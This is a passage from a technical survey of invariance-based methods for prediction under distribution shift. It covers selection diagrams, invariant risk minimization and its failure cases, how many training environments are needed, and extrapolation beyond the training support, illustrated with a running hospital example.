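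Now suppose instead that the new hospital gives more fluids to patients who receive more antibiotics, so that X5 := X2 + N5. The new arrow starts at X2, a forbidden covariate, so the amount of fluids now carries information about Y. The best prediction becomes (2·X1 + 2·X4 + 3·X5 − d)/5, which depends on d, so the set {X1, X4, X5} is no longer invariant. The old formula happens to keep its squared error of 0.5 here, although the best one now achieves 0.4. In a nonlinear model, the old formula's error can increase. For example, if large amounts of fluids made the marker unreadable, the old predictor would underestimate how sick the patients who got them in the new hospital are.

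Kühne and colleagues consider the limits realistic for actions that people choose before they see the consequences, such as a treatment based on baseline measurements. The limits are less realistic when people adapt to what they observe, for example by changing one input after seeing how the system responded to another. The lemma also requires the analyst to know the training graph and the targets, and training data do not show which arrows a new environment will add. Whether the lemma extends to graphs with hidden variables is an open question.

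### Selection diagrams

In the conditions above, a general rule fixes what may change between environments. In transportability theory, the branch of causal inference that studies when findings from one population apply to another, the analyst specifies what may change. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, use the theory's main tool, the *selection diagram*. The analyst draws the causal graph and, for each pair of environments, adds a selection node with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments. If a set of covariates d-separates Y from the selection node for a training environment and the new one, then Y given that set has the same distribution in both.

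For a new hospital that may prescribe differently, the selection node has arrows into X1 and X2. Conditioning on X1 alone d-separates the selection node from Y, but conditioning on both X1 and X2 does not. If a national protocol governs prescribing, the analyst can omit the arrow into X2 and use both covariates.

A selection diagram can also license predictions that no invariant set can give. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call a representation, meaning any function of the covariates, *transportable* if the diagram and the training data together determine the mean of Y given that representation in the new environment. Different training environments may supply different parts of the answer. Suppose that a blood marker is now X4 := Y + c + N4, where c depends on the laboratory equipment, and that there are no fluids. The first training hospital has d = 0 and c = 0, and the second has d = 2 and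 c = 2. As before, m is 0 in one and 2 in the other. The analyst knows that the new hospital prescribes like the first and uses the same equipment as the second. Then

P_new(y | x1, x2, x4) ∝ P(y | x1) × P_1(x2 | y) × P_2(x4 | y),

where P_1 and P_2 are the distributions in the two training hospitals and P(y | x1) is the same in both. The best prediction is (X1 + X2 + X4 − 2)/3, with a squared error of 1/3. The only set that is invariant in training is {X1}, with a squared error of 1.

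Jalaldoust and Bareinboim found a similar ordering on simulated data. A pooled predictor did only slightly better than random guessing, a predictor based on the best invariant representation did better, and one that combined the sources according to the true diagram did much better than either once the samples were large. When the diagram doesn't determine a single answer, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how to bound a predictor's error in the new environment.

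For analysts who cannot draw the diagram, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose an assumption called *stability of mechanisms*. Under this assumption, the causal graph is the same everywhere, and any mechanism that is the same in all training environments is also the same in the new one. In their example, photographs of cats and dogs are taken in one room in spring and summer, for use in the fall. If the rule for switching on the lights was the same in spring and summer, it will be the same in the fall, even though the amount of sunlight changes. If the rule changed between spring and summer, it may change in any way in the fall. Together with a version of faithfulness for representations, this assumption implies that a representation is transportable exactly when it is invariant in training.

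In world A, this rule implies that d will stay at 0, because it was 0 in both training hospitals. It therefore rules out the hospital with d = 2 through an assumption that cannot be checked with training data. The rule also cannot express that the new environment must differ from the old ones. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of economic data from the US and China with India as the target. An economist would not expect India's economy to be identical to either, but the rule always allows for that possibility.

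Faithfulness is a stronger assumption for representations than for sets of covariates, because a function of the covariates can itself create a cancellation. In an example by Kühne and colleagues, Y is standard normal noise, X1 := δ + Y + N1 and X2 := δ + N2, where δ varies between environments. No set that contains X1 is invariant, but the difference X1 − X2 does not depend on δ. The predictor (X1 − X2)/3 meets the IRM criterion and has a squared error of 2/3 in every training environment, compared with 1 for the constant prediction 0. If a new environment replaces X1 with pure noise and leaves X2 unchanged, the difference is independent of Y, and the squared error becomes 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is worse than predicting 0.

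Even under covariate shift, a summary of the covariates may not be invariant. Suppose that patients have up to two symptoms, and that in every hospital the risk is 80 per cent for those with only the first and 20 per cent for those with only the second. If the summary is the number of symptoms, the risk among patients with exactly one can lie anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on what share of them has each symptom. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove this for sums of any number of binary covariates with unequal effects. A model that compresses its inputs can thus lose an invariance that the inputs had.

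### Other kinds of invariance

Some methods for learning representations make the distribution of the representation itself, or its distribution given Y, the same across environments, rather than the distribution of Y given the representation. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) work out which of these fits which causal structure.

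They start from a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand and performed differently from clinic to clinic, possibly because of differences in lighting, cameras and the use of eye drops. Lighting affects the photograph and not the disease, but the two may still be correlated, for instance if staff more often leave the light on for patients who see badly. In general, Wang and Veitch assume an unrecorded factor that affects the covariates but not Y, and a hidden variable that affects both this factor and Y. Environments differ only in the distribution of the hidden variable. They prove that three families of causal graph fit this description, and that the part of the covariates untouched by the unrecorded factor has a different invariance in each:

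- If Y causes the covariates, as the disease causes what the photograph shows, the distribution of this part given Y is invariant.
- If the covariates include both causes and effects of Y, as with a broad set of medical tests, Y given this part is invariant.
- If the covariates affect Y and the hidden variable also affects Y, as when cheerful readers rate cheerful product reviews as helpful, only the distribution of this part is invariant.

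A predictor built on the untouched part is optimal in every environment only for the medical tests. In the retina case, its error can grow, but only to the extent that the disease's frequency changes. Suppose a sign of disease appears in 90 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones in every environment. A patient with the sign then has a 50 per cent chance of being ill where one patient in ten is ill, and a 79 per cent chance where three in ten are. For the product reviews, there is no guarantee without further assumptions.

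Enforcing the wrong invariance can make a representation depend more on the lighting. Wang and Veitch also found that people who use IRM routinely rebalance the data so that each label is equally common in every environment, often without reporting it. With this rebalancing, IRM suits the causal structure of the retina photographs instead of that of the medical tests. Even the toy example in the original IRM paper works only with the rebalancing.

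The table compares the conditions.

| Condition | What the new environment may change | What it may not change | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A1'), from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues | Anything that leaves Y given X_S* alone | Y given X_S* | Only with labels from the new environment |
| Fixed graph, faithfulness and informative training environments (Pfister and colleagues) | The covariate mechanisms on the list of interventions, by any amount | The mechanism of Y; the graph | No, because nobody observes the intervention variables |
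| Persisting independences and no direct effect on Y (Magliacane and colleagues) | Unknown covariate mechanisms, with hidden confounders allowed | Independences that involve Y; Y directly | Partly, with unlabelled data from the new environment |
| Known graph and known targets (Kühne and colleagues) | Mechanisms of the targets, including new arrows into them | The mechanism of Y; no new arrows from Y or forbidden covariates, and no cycles | Not the limits on new arrows |
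| Selection diagram (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim) | Every mechanism that the analyst marks | Every mechanism that the analyst leaves unmarked | Only for differences between training environments |
| Stability of mechanisms and faithfulness for representations (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim) | Mechanisms that differed in training | Mechanisms that were the same throughout training; the graph | Not from training data |
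| Shift in a hidden common cause (Wang and Veitch) | The distribution of the hidden variable | Every causal mechanism | The invariance in training, but not the choice of causal structure |

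## How many training environments are needed, and how must they differ?

What varies between training hospitals matters more than how many there are. The two training hospitals of the running model leave two candidate sets, {X1} and {X1, X2}. A third hospital with even sicker patients (m = 5, d = 0) would eliminate neither set, nor would a hundred more with d = 0. A single hospital with d = 2 would eliminate {X1, X2}.

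Patel splits the usual requirement of "sufficiently diverse" environments into two conditions. *Descendant activation* requires that, for every set containing a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments. *Parent activation* requires the same for every set that lacks a parent of Y. If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants. The original two hospitals satisfy only parent activation, so {X1, X2} is invariant across them. In the toy model of Pfister and colleagues, only X2 shifts, and the empty set is invariant because parent activation fails. Their requirement that environments be informative plays a similar role but doesn't separate the two conditions. Parent activation can fail even when every parent shifts. For example, if harm levels off in very severe infections, a shift in severity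 can move patients into that range, where shifts in the other parents no longer matter.

Two hospitals can be enough. With (m, d) = (0, 0) in one and (2, 2) in the other, only {X1} passes. But if the second hospital has (2, 1), the mean of Y given X2 alone is 2·X2/3 in both, so {X2} passes too. Its squared error is 0.67, against 1 for {X1}, so a rule that picks the most accurate accepted set would choose {X2}, even though X2 is an effect of Y. In a new hospital with (0, 2), the squared error of that choice would be 2.44. Adding more hospitals doesn't rule out {X2} if m = 2d in all of them, which could happen if doctors prescribe more freely where patients are sicker. One hospital where m ≠ 2d is enough to rule it out.

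*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which the strength of an effect changes. X2 is Y/2 plus noise in the first environment and 2Y plus noise in the second, yet the regression slope of Y on X2 is 0.4 in both. The residual variance is 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second, so a test that also compares residual variances would reject {X2}.

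### Learned representations and the IRM penalty

A subset of covariates is a natural object when the covariates are age and blood pressure. With photographs, no single pixel has a stable relationship with the response, so the modeller has to learn what to hold invariant. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation Φ, a function of the raw inputs, and a predictor w that takes Φ(X) as its input. Writing R_e for the expected error in environment e, the objective is

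minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every training environment.

For squared error, the best predictor is the mean of Y given Φ(X), so the constraint requires this mean to be the same in all training environments at every value of Φ(X) they share. Choosing a subset of covariates is the special case in which Φ deletes the others.

The constraint contains an optimisation of its own for each environment, which makes the problem hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is just a multiplier fixed at 1:

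minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down would not reduce the error in environment e. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the running model we can list every linear predictor a·X1 + b·X2 with zero penalty. Each hospital gives one quadratic equation in a and b, whose solutions form an ellipse. The ellipses for m = 0 and m = 2 cross at four points, which are the predictors 0, X1, (X1 + X2)/2 and (X2 − X1)/2. Only X1 and (X1 + X2)/2 are invariant. Given (X2 − X1)/2, the mean of Y is m + (X2 − X1)/2, which differs between the hospitals. The penalty is still zero because it measures only whether multiplying the prediction by a constant would help, and here the correction is to add m. Every hospital with d = 0 gives an ellipse through the same four points. Adding a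 hospital with m = 0 and d = 2 leaves only 0 and X1.

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a constant zero passes, and relied on the error term in the objective to rule out such solutions. With the original two hospitals, the error term does rule out both non-invariant predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it favours a non-invariant predictor. Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 is a copy of Y with the sign flipped 10 per cent of the time, and X2 is a copy of Y with the sign flipped at a rate that depends on the environment. The table gives half the mean squared error of three predictors, all fitted to two environments where the flip rates of X2 are 20 and 25 per cent.

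| Predictor | Flip rate 20% (training) | Flip rate 25% (training) | Flip rate 90% (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM objective | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty version, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalty version relies on X2 even more than the pooled predictor does, and does worse in the new environment. More training environments would not fix this. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two environments with different flip rates determine which predictors have zero penalty, and that adding any number of environments with flip rates below 28 per cent does not change which of those predictors is chosen. The penalty does select the invariant predictor in the setting Arjovsky and colleagues used as motivation, where X1 flips 25 per cent of the time and X2 flips 10 and 20 per cent of the time in training. When X2 flips 90 per cent of the time, that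 predictor's loss is 0.375, against 0.985 for the pooled one.

### Counting environments in linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove when invariance in training extends to all environments, for linear models. They assume that Y is a linear function of some hidden features plus noise ε, and that the p observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features and others that may vary freely with the environment. Let r be the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent directions of the input that it keeps. The training environments lie in *linear general position* of degree r if there are more than p − r + p/r of them and, for every non-zero vector v,

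dim span { E_e[X Xᵀ] v − E_e[X ε] : e in training } > p − r.

Let β be the weights of the invariant predictor, so that β + v is a wrong predictor. Up to a factor of 2, the vector in braces is the gradient of the squared error of β + v in environment e, the direction in which the error rises fastest. A representation of rank r ignores p − r directions of the input. The wrong predictor can look optimal on top of it only if the gradients from all the environments lie within those ignored directions, which is impossible if the gradients span more than p − r dimensions.

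In the running model, adding v = (−1/2, 1/2) to the invariant predictor X1 gives (X1 + X2)/2, whose gradient is zero in every hospital with d = 0. No number of such hospitals is therefore in linear general position. Arjovsky and colleagues show that violations of this condition have measure zero, so environments whose statistics came from a smooth random distribution would almost surely satisfy it. But a mechanism that stays the same across environments produces the exact coincidence a violation requires, and unchanged mechanisms are not unusual.

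The required number of environments grows with the number of inputs, which Arjovsky and colleagues call pessimistic. They simulated three environments with 20 inputs, 10 of which were causes of Y, and found that IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than a pooled regression or invariant causal prediction, although the formula requires more than 12 environments for r = 10.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) find an exact threshold for the number of environments needed in classification. In their model, Y is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. The invariant features are normal with mean Y·μ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same in every environment. The q *environmental features* have mean Y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which both vary by environment. The modeller sees all the features mixed together without loss of information, and has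 unlimited data from E environments.

If the mixture is linear, the best solution to the exact IRM objective uses only the invariant features when E > q, under mild conditions on the means and variances. When E ≤ q and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the IRM constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. This is possible because some combination of environmental features happens to have the same relationship with Y in all E environments. Each environment imposes one equation on the combination's q weights, and with E ≤ q the equations have a solution.

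For example, suppose half the patients are ill, and there are two blood markers with variance 1 and one invariant feature with mean ±1 and variance 1. The markers have means ±2 and ±1 in the first hospital, and ±1 and ±2 in the second. Neither marker is invariant, but their sum has mean ±3 and variance 2 in both hospitals. A classifier that uses only the sum is right for 98 per cent of patients, one that uses only the invariant feature for 84 per cent, and one that uses both for 99 per cent. If the markers reverse in a new hospital, with means ∓2 and ∓1, the classifier that uses both is right for about 7 per cent. A third training hospital would rule out the sum, unless its marker means also happened to add up to ±3.

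### Flexible representations

In a linear model, each new environment removes some of the wrong solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the representation can be any function. They construct a predictor whose representation outputs only the invariant features near the environmental means seen in training. Everywhere else, the representation outputs all the features, and the predictor behaves like the pooled one.

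With 100 environmental features of variance 1, one version of this construction differs from the best invariant predictor for at most about four training patients in a million. Its IRM penalty is therefore tiny, and its training error can be lower than the invariant predictor's. In a hospital whose environmental means are far from all those in training, it matches the pooled predictor for almost every patient. If the relationship between the environmental features and Y is also strongly reversed there, its error rate can exceed 95 per cent.

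This theorem proves that a bad solution exists and scores well on the objective. It doesn't prove that training a neural network will find that solution, but the objective doesn't favor the good solution over it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is safe in this setting only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, and in that case they would expect a pooled predictor to do about as well.

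*On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2021) describes a similar problem, which it calls *over-matching*. In its example, one training environment has inputs between 0 and 2, and the other between 3 and 5. A representation shifts part of the second range and flips the rest, so that it lands exactly on the first. The distributions of the representation given Y and of Y given the representation are the same in both environments, and the training error is zero. When an unseen environment differs from the second by a small shift, the error is as large as the shift.

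They also prove a bound for methods that match the distribution of the representation within each class:

error in the new environment ≤ average training error + κ + α·ε.

Errors here are averages over classes. The term κ measures how far the representations still differ between training environments, ε is the distance from the new environment to the nearest training one, and α, between 0 and 1, is the largest difference in how the representation treats two inputs. More environments help if one of them is close to the new one. Shui and colleagues recommend smooth representations to reduce α, but this works only if the representation is random, because α is 1 for any deterministic representation that isn't constant.

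### Recovering the invariant features directly

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two methods that avoid the IRM objective in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Both methods look for the directions of the input that do not change between environments, then fit an ordinary classifier to those directions.

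The first, ISR-Mean, computes the average input among positive cases in each environment. These averages differ only along environmental directions, so principal component analysis separates the directions that vary from those that don't. Like IRM, the method needs at least q + 1 environments, because fewer can't expose all q environmental directions.

The second, ISR-Cov, compares covariance matrices instead. Among positive cases, the difference between the covariance matrices of two environments is (σ_1² − σ_2²)·B Bᵀ, where the columns of B are the environmental directions. If the two variances differ, the column space of this matrix contains every environmental direction, so two environments are enough for any q.

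ISR-Cov needs so few environments because it assumes that all the environmental features in an environment have the same variance, so a change in that variance affects all of them at once. If the variance of the first blood marker differs between two hospitals but that of the second does not, ISR-Cov would keep the second marker as invariant, even if its mean varies widely between hospitals. The method also assumes that the invariant features have the same covariance given Y everywhere, so it would give wrong results if their spread differed at one hospital.

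Wang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data with five invariant and five environmental features. ISR-Mean matched a classifier given the invariant features once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with two environments on the data sets where the variances differed.

A later paper, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes. Each class has its own mean in each environment, so with k classes about q/k + 1 environments are enough, as long as the means aren't redundant. Regression again requires q + 1. The table compares the requirements for 5 invariant and 100 environmental features.

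| Result | Environments needed | What must differ between them |
|---|---|---|
| Linear general position, rank 5 (Arjovsky and colleagues) | More than 121 | The error gradients of every wrong predictor |
| Exact IRM, two classes (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | 101 | The means of the environmental features, in every direction |
| ISR-Mean, two classes (Wang and colleagues) | 101 | The same |
| ISR-Mean, ten classes (Wang and colleagues) | 11 | The means of the environmental features across classes and environments together |
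| ISR-Cov, two classes (Wang and colleagues) | 2 | The one variance that all environmental features share |

### Environments from a known family

Assumptions about the family that the environments come from can also reduce the number needed. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that depend on a parameter θ, such as the size of a hospital. If the distribution of the data is an *analytic* function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, its behaviour on one interval determines its behaviour everywhere. For inputs and responses with finitely many values, almost any two distinct environments then suffice for the exact IRM constraint, though their proof for the penalty version needs a whole range of environments. Continuity in θ would not be enough, because d could be 0 for every hospital below a certain size and then rise gradually, and we could not learn this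 from even infinitely many small hospitals. Analyticity is a strong assumption here because it rules out any mechanism that stays exactly constant over a range of hospitals and changes outside it.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume instead that the training environments are a random sample from the family, and that at least one classifier in the modeller's chosen class does reasonably well in every environment. They assume nothing about causes. Their method picks the classifier whose worst error across the training environments is lowest. The number of environments it needs depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest group of environments such that, however one divides the group in two, some classifier does well on one part and badly on the other. If all the environments are similar, the dimension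 is 1. In general, it is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is.

The guarantee allows failure in a small fraction of environments. If one hospital in ten has d = 2, a guarantee that covers 90 per cent of hospitals still allows failure in all of the d = 2 hospitals. The modeller needs to sample 29 hospitals to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with d = 2.

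The number of patients per hospital matters too. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives bounds where the required sample per domain is inversely proportional to the number of domains. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, find a similar trade-off in a linear model with normally distributed data, but add a *separation* parameter, which measures how much the average of the non-invariant features, given the invariant ones, differs between environments. In the running model, separation is the spread in d, so differences in m don't affect it. If the separation is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features.

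Under one kind of shift, the required sample per environment is proportional to 1/(number of environments × separation²). Doubling the separation therefore reduces the number of patients needed per hospital as much as quadrupling the number of hospitals. This holds only if the shifts expose every non-invariant direction. When the environments shift only the means, E environments can expose at most E − 1 directions, so exposing all q non-invariant directions again requires at least q + 1 environments.

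### The cost of finding an invariant set

With enough suitable environments, the modeller still has to find the invariant set, and 50 covariates have about 10¹⁵ subsets. Using two environments, Madaleno and colleagues found that the running time of invariant causal prediction grew exponentially with the number of variables, while the running time of their single hierarchical regression grew much more slowly.

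Gu and colleagues prove that the difficulty is not specific to one algorithm. They ask whether any non-empty set of covariates has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments whose covariances are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. They show that this question is NP-hard by translating a standard logic puzzle into it. The puzzle asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every condition in a list. A fast method for finding invariant sets would also solve the puzzle quickly, and with it every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. The problem stays hard when the environments differ enough to identify the best invariant set, and when every non-invariant set is far from invariant.

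Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for learned directions. They construct cases with two environments in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm for these cases would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. Their result is weaker than an NP-hardness proof because it depends on that assumption.

Both results concern the worst case, and a modeller who knows more about the data can do better. ISR-Cov takes little more computing than one ordinary classifier fit, because it assumes a model that specifies exactly how the environmental features vary. Gu and colleagues propose a compromise for regression. They fit a pooled regression that penalizes each covariate more heavily the more its inclusion makes predictions vary between environments. The user can limit the computation spent on measuring this variation. With little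 computation, the method finds the invariant predictor only under additional conditions on how the covariates relate to one another. With the full amount, it is as reliable as an exhaustive search. Raising the penalty's weight gradually moves the result from the pooled predictor to the invariant one.

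## What happens when covariates take values never seen in training?

An invariant set may still predict poorly in a new hospital. The range of covariate values that can occur in an environment is its *support*. Invariance compares two environments only at values in both supports, so it does not constrain predictions at values outside the support of every training hospital. This problem does not appear in the running model because X1 is normal, so any value can occur in any hospital, and because every mechanism is linear.

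Suppose instead that severity, X1, lies between 0 and 1 in every training hospital and that Y := f(X1) + NY, with NY standard normal. The function could be f(x) = x, or it could equal x up to 1 and stay at 1 above that, because the harm has reached its maximum. Both functions produce the same training data. In both cases X1 is the only parent of Y and the mechanism of Y never changes, so {X1} is invariant in training and in any new hospital.

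A new hospital admits patients with X1 = 3. A modeller who has learned the identity function predicts 3. If the true function is flat above 1, the mean of Y is 1, so the prediction is too high by 2 and its expected squared error rises from 1 to 5. The prediction fails even though assumption (A1') holds, and training on more patients with X1 between 0 and 1 would not help.

The prediction then depends on the choice of method. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) compares how common methods behave outside the support. A linear regression continues its straight line, so it would predict 3 here. Random forests and other tree ensembles usually predict a constant, which here would be about 1. Neural networks can fit the training data almost perfectly and then predict nearly anything outside it.

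### Generalisation as a worst-case problem

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when training data determine a good predictor for new values. They describe the data with two equations:

- X := g(A) + h2(H, NX)
- Y := f(X) + h1(H, NY)

Here X contains all the covariates, H contains hidden confounders, and A is an optional measured variable that affects Y only through X. They call f the *causal function*. An intervention changes the equation for X or for A and leaves the equation for Y alone. For a class of interventions I, the goal is the function with the smallest worst-case error:

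minimise over functions h: the largest value of E_i[(Y − h(X))²] over all interventions i in I.

A solution to this problem, called a *minimax* solution, depends on the true model, and several models may produce the same training data. Christiansen and colleagues therefore say that the training distribution admits generalisation to I if, for every ε > 0, there is a single function whose worst-case error is within ε of the lowest possible in every model that fits the training distribution. Worlds A and B fail this condition when I includes d = 0 and d = 2, because they have different minimax solutions.

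A class of interventions is *support-reducing* if X stays within its training support under all of them, and *support-extending* if some intervention takes X outside it. The results use two assumptions:

- Assumption 1: the training distribution determines f on the support of X.
- Assumption 2: two functions in the modeller's chosen class that agree on the support of X agree everywhere.

Worlds A and B violate Assumption 1 because the training data fit both of their causal functions, X1 and (X1 + X2)/2. The identity function and the function with a ceiling satisfy Assumption 1 but violate Assumption 2.

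The interventions must also be *well-behaved*, because generalisation can fail under unrestricted interventions even if Assumption 1 holds. A class of interventions is well-behaved if at least one intervention makes X independent of H, as a randomised trial would, or if every intervention preserves the way H enters X, as adding a constant to X would.

Assumption 1 is enough for well-behaved, support-reducing interventions (Proposition 4.3). A modeller who knows f on the support can recover each training patient's noise term as Y − f(X). If the intervention in a new hospital adds s to X, for example, the same patient would have covariates X + s and response f(X + s) plus the old noise term. The modeller can therefore work out the whole new distribution, including the hidden confounding, provided that X + s stays in the support. If some intervention removes the confounding, f is itself a minimax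 solution, and the modeller again needs only its values on the support.

Support-extending interventions require evaluating f(X + s) at values that did not occur in training. By Proposition 4.4, Assumptions 1 and 2 together are enough for these interventions if they are well-behaved. The new distribution can then be arbitrarily far from the training distribution by any usual distance measure.

According to Proposition 4.7, this fails if the class contains all continuous functions and the new values of X fill some region outside the support. For any predictor and any number c, some model fits the training distribution and makes the predictor's worst-case error exceed the best possible worst-case error by at least c. The proof constructs a causal function that agrees with the true one on the support but differs from the modeller's predictor by as much as we like in the new region. No training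 patient is in that region, so the training distribution stays the same. If the modeller predicts 3 at X1 = 3, f(3) could be 13, with an expected squared error of 101. The function can still be continuous because it can climb gradually between 1 and 3.

### Rules for continuing a function

Assumption 2 holds for polynomials of a fixed degree if X takes enough different values in training. It also holds for differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the support. Weaker restrictions give a range of possible values for f outside the support instead of a single value. The table shows what several restrictions imply when f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1.

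| Restriction on f | Possible values of f(3) |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Any number |
| Never decreasing | 1 or more |
| Slope between −1 and 1 everywhere | −1 to 3 |
| Constant outside the support | 1 |
| Differentiable, and linear outside the support | 3 |
| Slope never outside the range observed in training | 3 |

Christiansen and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee for functions with slopes of at most K. If every intervention removes the confounding, any function in the class that matches f on the training support has a worst-case error within 4δ²K² of the lowest in the class, where δ is the greatest distance from a new value to that support. Here K = 1 and δ = 2, so the bound is 16. A modeller who predicts 3 when the truth is −1 reaches this bound, because the squared difference is 16.

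The last restriction in the table comes from Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*. They assume that the derivatives of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the support than inside it, and derive upper and lower bounds on f. The bounds coincide inside the support and usually move apart with distance from it. In this example the bounds stay together because the slope was exactly 1 throughout training. A function that levels off violates the assumption, since its slope of 0 is lower than any slope in the training range.

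The bounds depend heavily on the order of the derivative used. Suppose f(x) = x²/2 between 0 and 1. Its slope there ranges from 0 to 1, so the first-order bounds put f(3) between 0.5 and 2.5. Its second derivative is 1 throughout, so the second-order bounds put f(3) at exactly 4.5. The training data fit both assumptions, but the assumptions can't both be true because they give conflicting values for f(3).

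### NILE

Christiansen and colleagues base a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) on linear continuation. It applies when a hidden variable confounds X and Y and the modeller has an *instrument*, a variable A that affects X, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects Y only through X.

1. Take the range of X in the training data and model f inside it as a flexible smooth curve, built from a fixed set of spline functions. Outside the range, continue the curve as a straight line with the slope it has at the edge.
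2. Choose the curve that minimises the sum of three terms: the squared residuals, λ times the squared part of the residuals that A can predict, and a penalty on roughness. The second term is there because the noise in Y is unrelated to A, so A should not predict the residuals of the true f.
3. Set λ to the smallest value at which a statistical test no longer detects a relationship between the residuals and A.

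With λ = 0 this is an ordinary regression, and hidden confounding biases it. The worst-case error of NILE converges to the lowest possible as the sample grows if the true f lies in the assumed class, the instrument carries enough information, and some intervention removes the confounding. The proof covers a version in which the modeller fixes the range and the splines beforehand.

Christiansen and colleagues compared NILE with a linearly extrapolating ordinary regression and a nonparametric instrumental-variable method in simulations with 200 observations each. Without confounding, NILE and the ordinary regression were indistinguishable. With confounding, the nonparametric method was slightly better than NILE inside the training range and much worse outside it. All the true functions were linear beyond the outer knots of their splines, so the results show how much linear extrapolation helps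 when it is correct. In the example with a ceiling, NILE would predict about 3 at X1 = 3 and be wrong by 2, like an ordinary linear regression.

### Support in classification

A linear regression can extrapolate because a linear function's values on a small region determine its values everywhere. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that linear classification lacks this advantage. In the paper's model, a label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features fall, and a fixed fraction of labels may be flipped at random.

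Suppose two blood measurements, Z1 and Z2, are the invariant features. In training, Z1 is between 1 and 2 for ill patients and between −2 and −1 for healthy ones, and Z2 is between −1 and 1 for everyone. The rules "ill if Z1 > 0" and "ill if Z1 + Z2/2 > 0" both classify every training patient correctly. For a new patient with Z1 = 1 and Z2 = −4, the first rule predicts illness and the second predicts health. If the response were numerical, even small variation in Z2 during training would show whether the response depends on Z2, but a label shows only which side of the boundary a patient is on.

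Ahuja and colleagues prove that when such a gap exists and the training features are bounded, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every new environment. They therefore assume *support overlap*, which means that every value the invariant features take in a new environment must occur in at least one training environment, though its frequency may change. Later theory has kept this kind of condition. For example, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training environments together cover every possible value of the causal factors.

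Even if the invariant features take only values seen in training, a classifier that also uses other features can fail in a new environment. In a simplified version of their example, Y = X1, both are 0 or 1, and X2 equals X1 with a probability above one half that varies by hospital. The rule "predict 1 if X1 + X2/2 > 3/4" is right for all four combinations of X1 and X2, so it has zero error in every training hospital and in any new hospital where X2 is still 0 or 1. Adding training hospitals with other probabilities would therefore not expose the problem. But if a new hospital has patients with X1 = 0 and X2 = 4, the rule misclassifies them. Both the pooled predictor and IRM may select such a rule, because it is optimal in every training environment.

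The proposed remedy is an *information bottleneck*, a preference for representations that retain as little information as possible while still predicting well. If X2 matches X1 90 per cent of the time, a representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1.47 bits, and one that keeps only X1 has 1 bit. Both allow perfect prediction, so the bottleneck selects X1. Used alone, the bottleneck can select the wrong features, for example when the response depends on two invariant features but one effect of the response predicts it slightly better with fewer bits. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add the bottleneck to IRM, using the variance of the predictions as a practical substitute for entropy. For classification, they prove that the combination works without overlap of the non-invariant features, though it still needs overlap of the invariant ones.

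Their experiments support the bottleneck more clearly than its combination with IRM. On a simulated classification task with three training environments, the error was 42 per cent for the pooled predictor, 45 per cent for IRM and zero for the bottleneck with or without IRM. With six environments, the error was 2 per cent for the bottleneck alone, 43 per cent for the combination and 46 per cent for IRM alone.

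### Familiar values in new proportions

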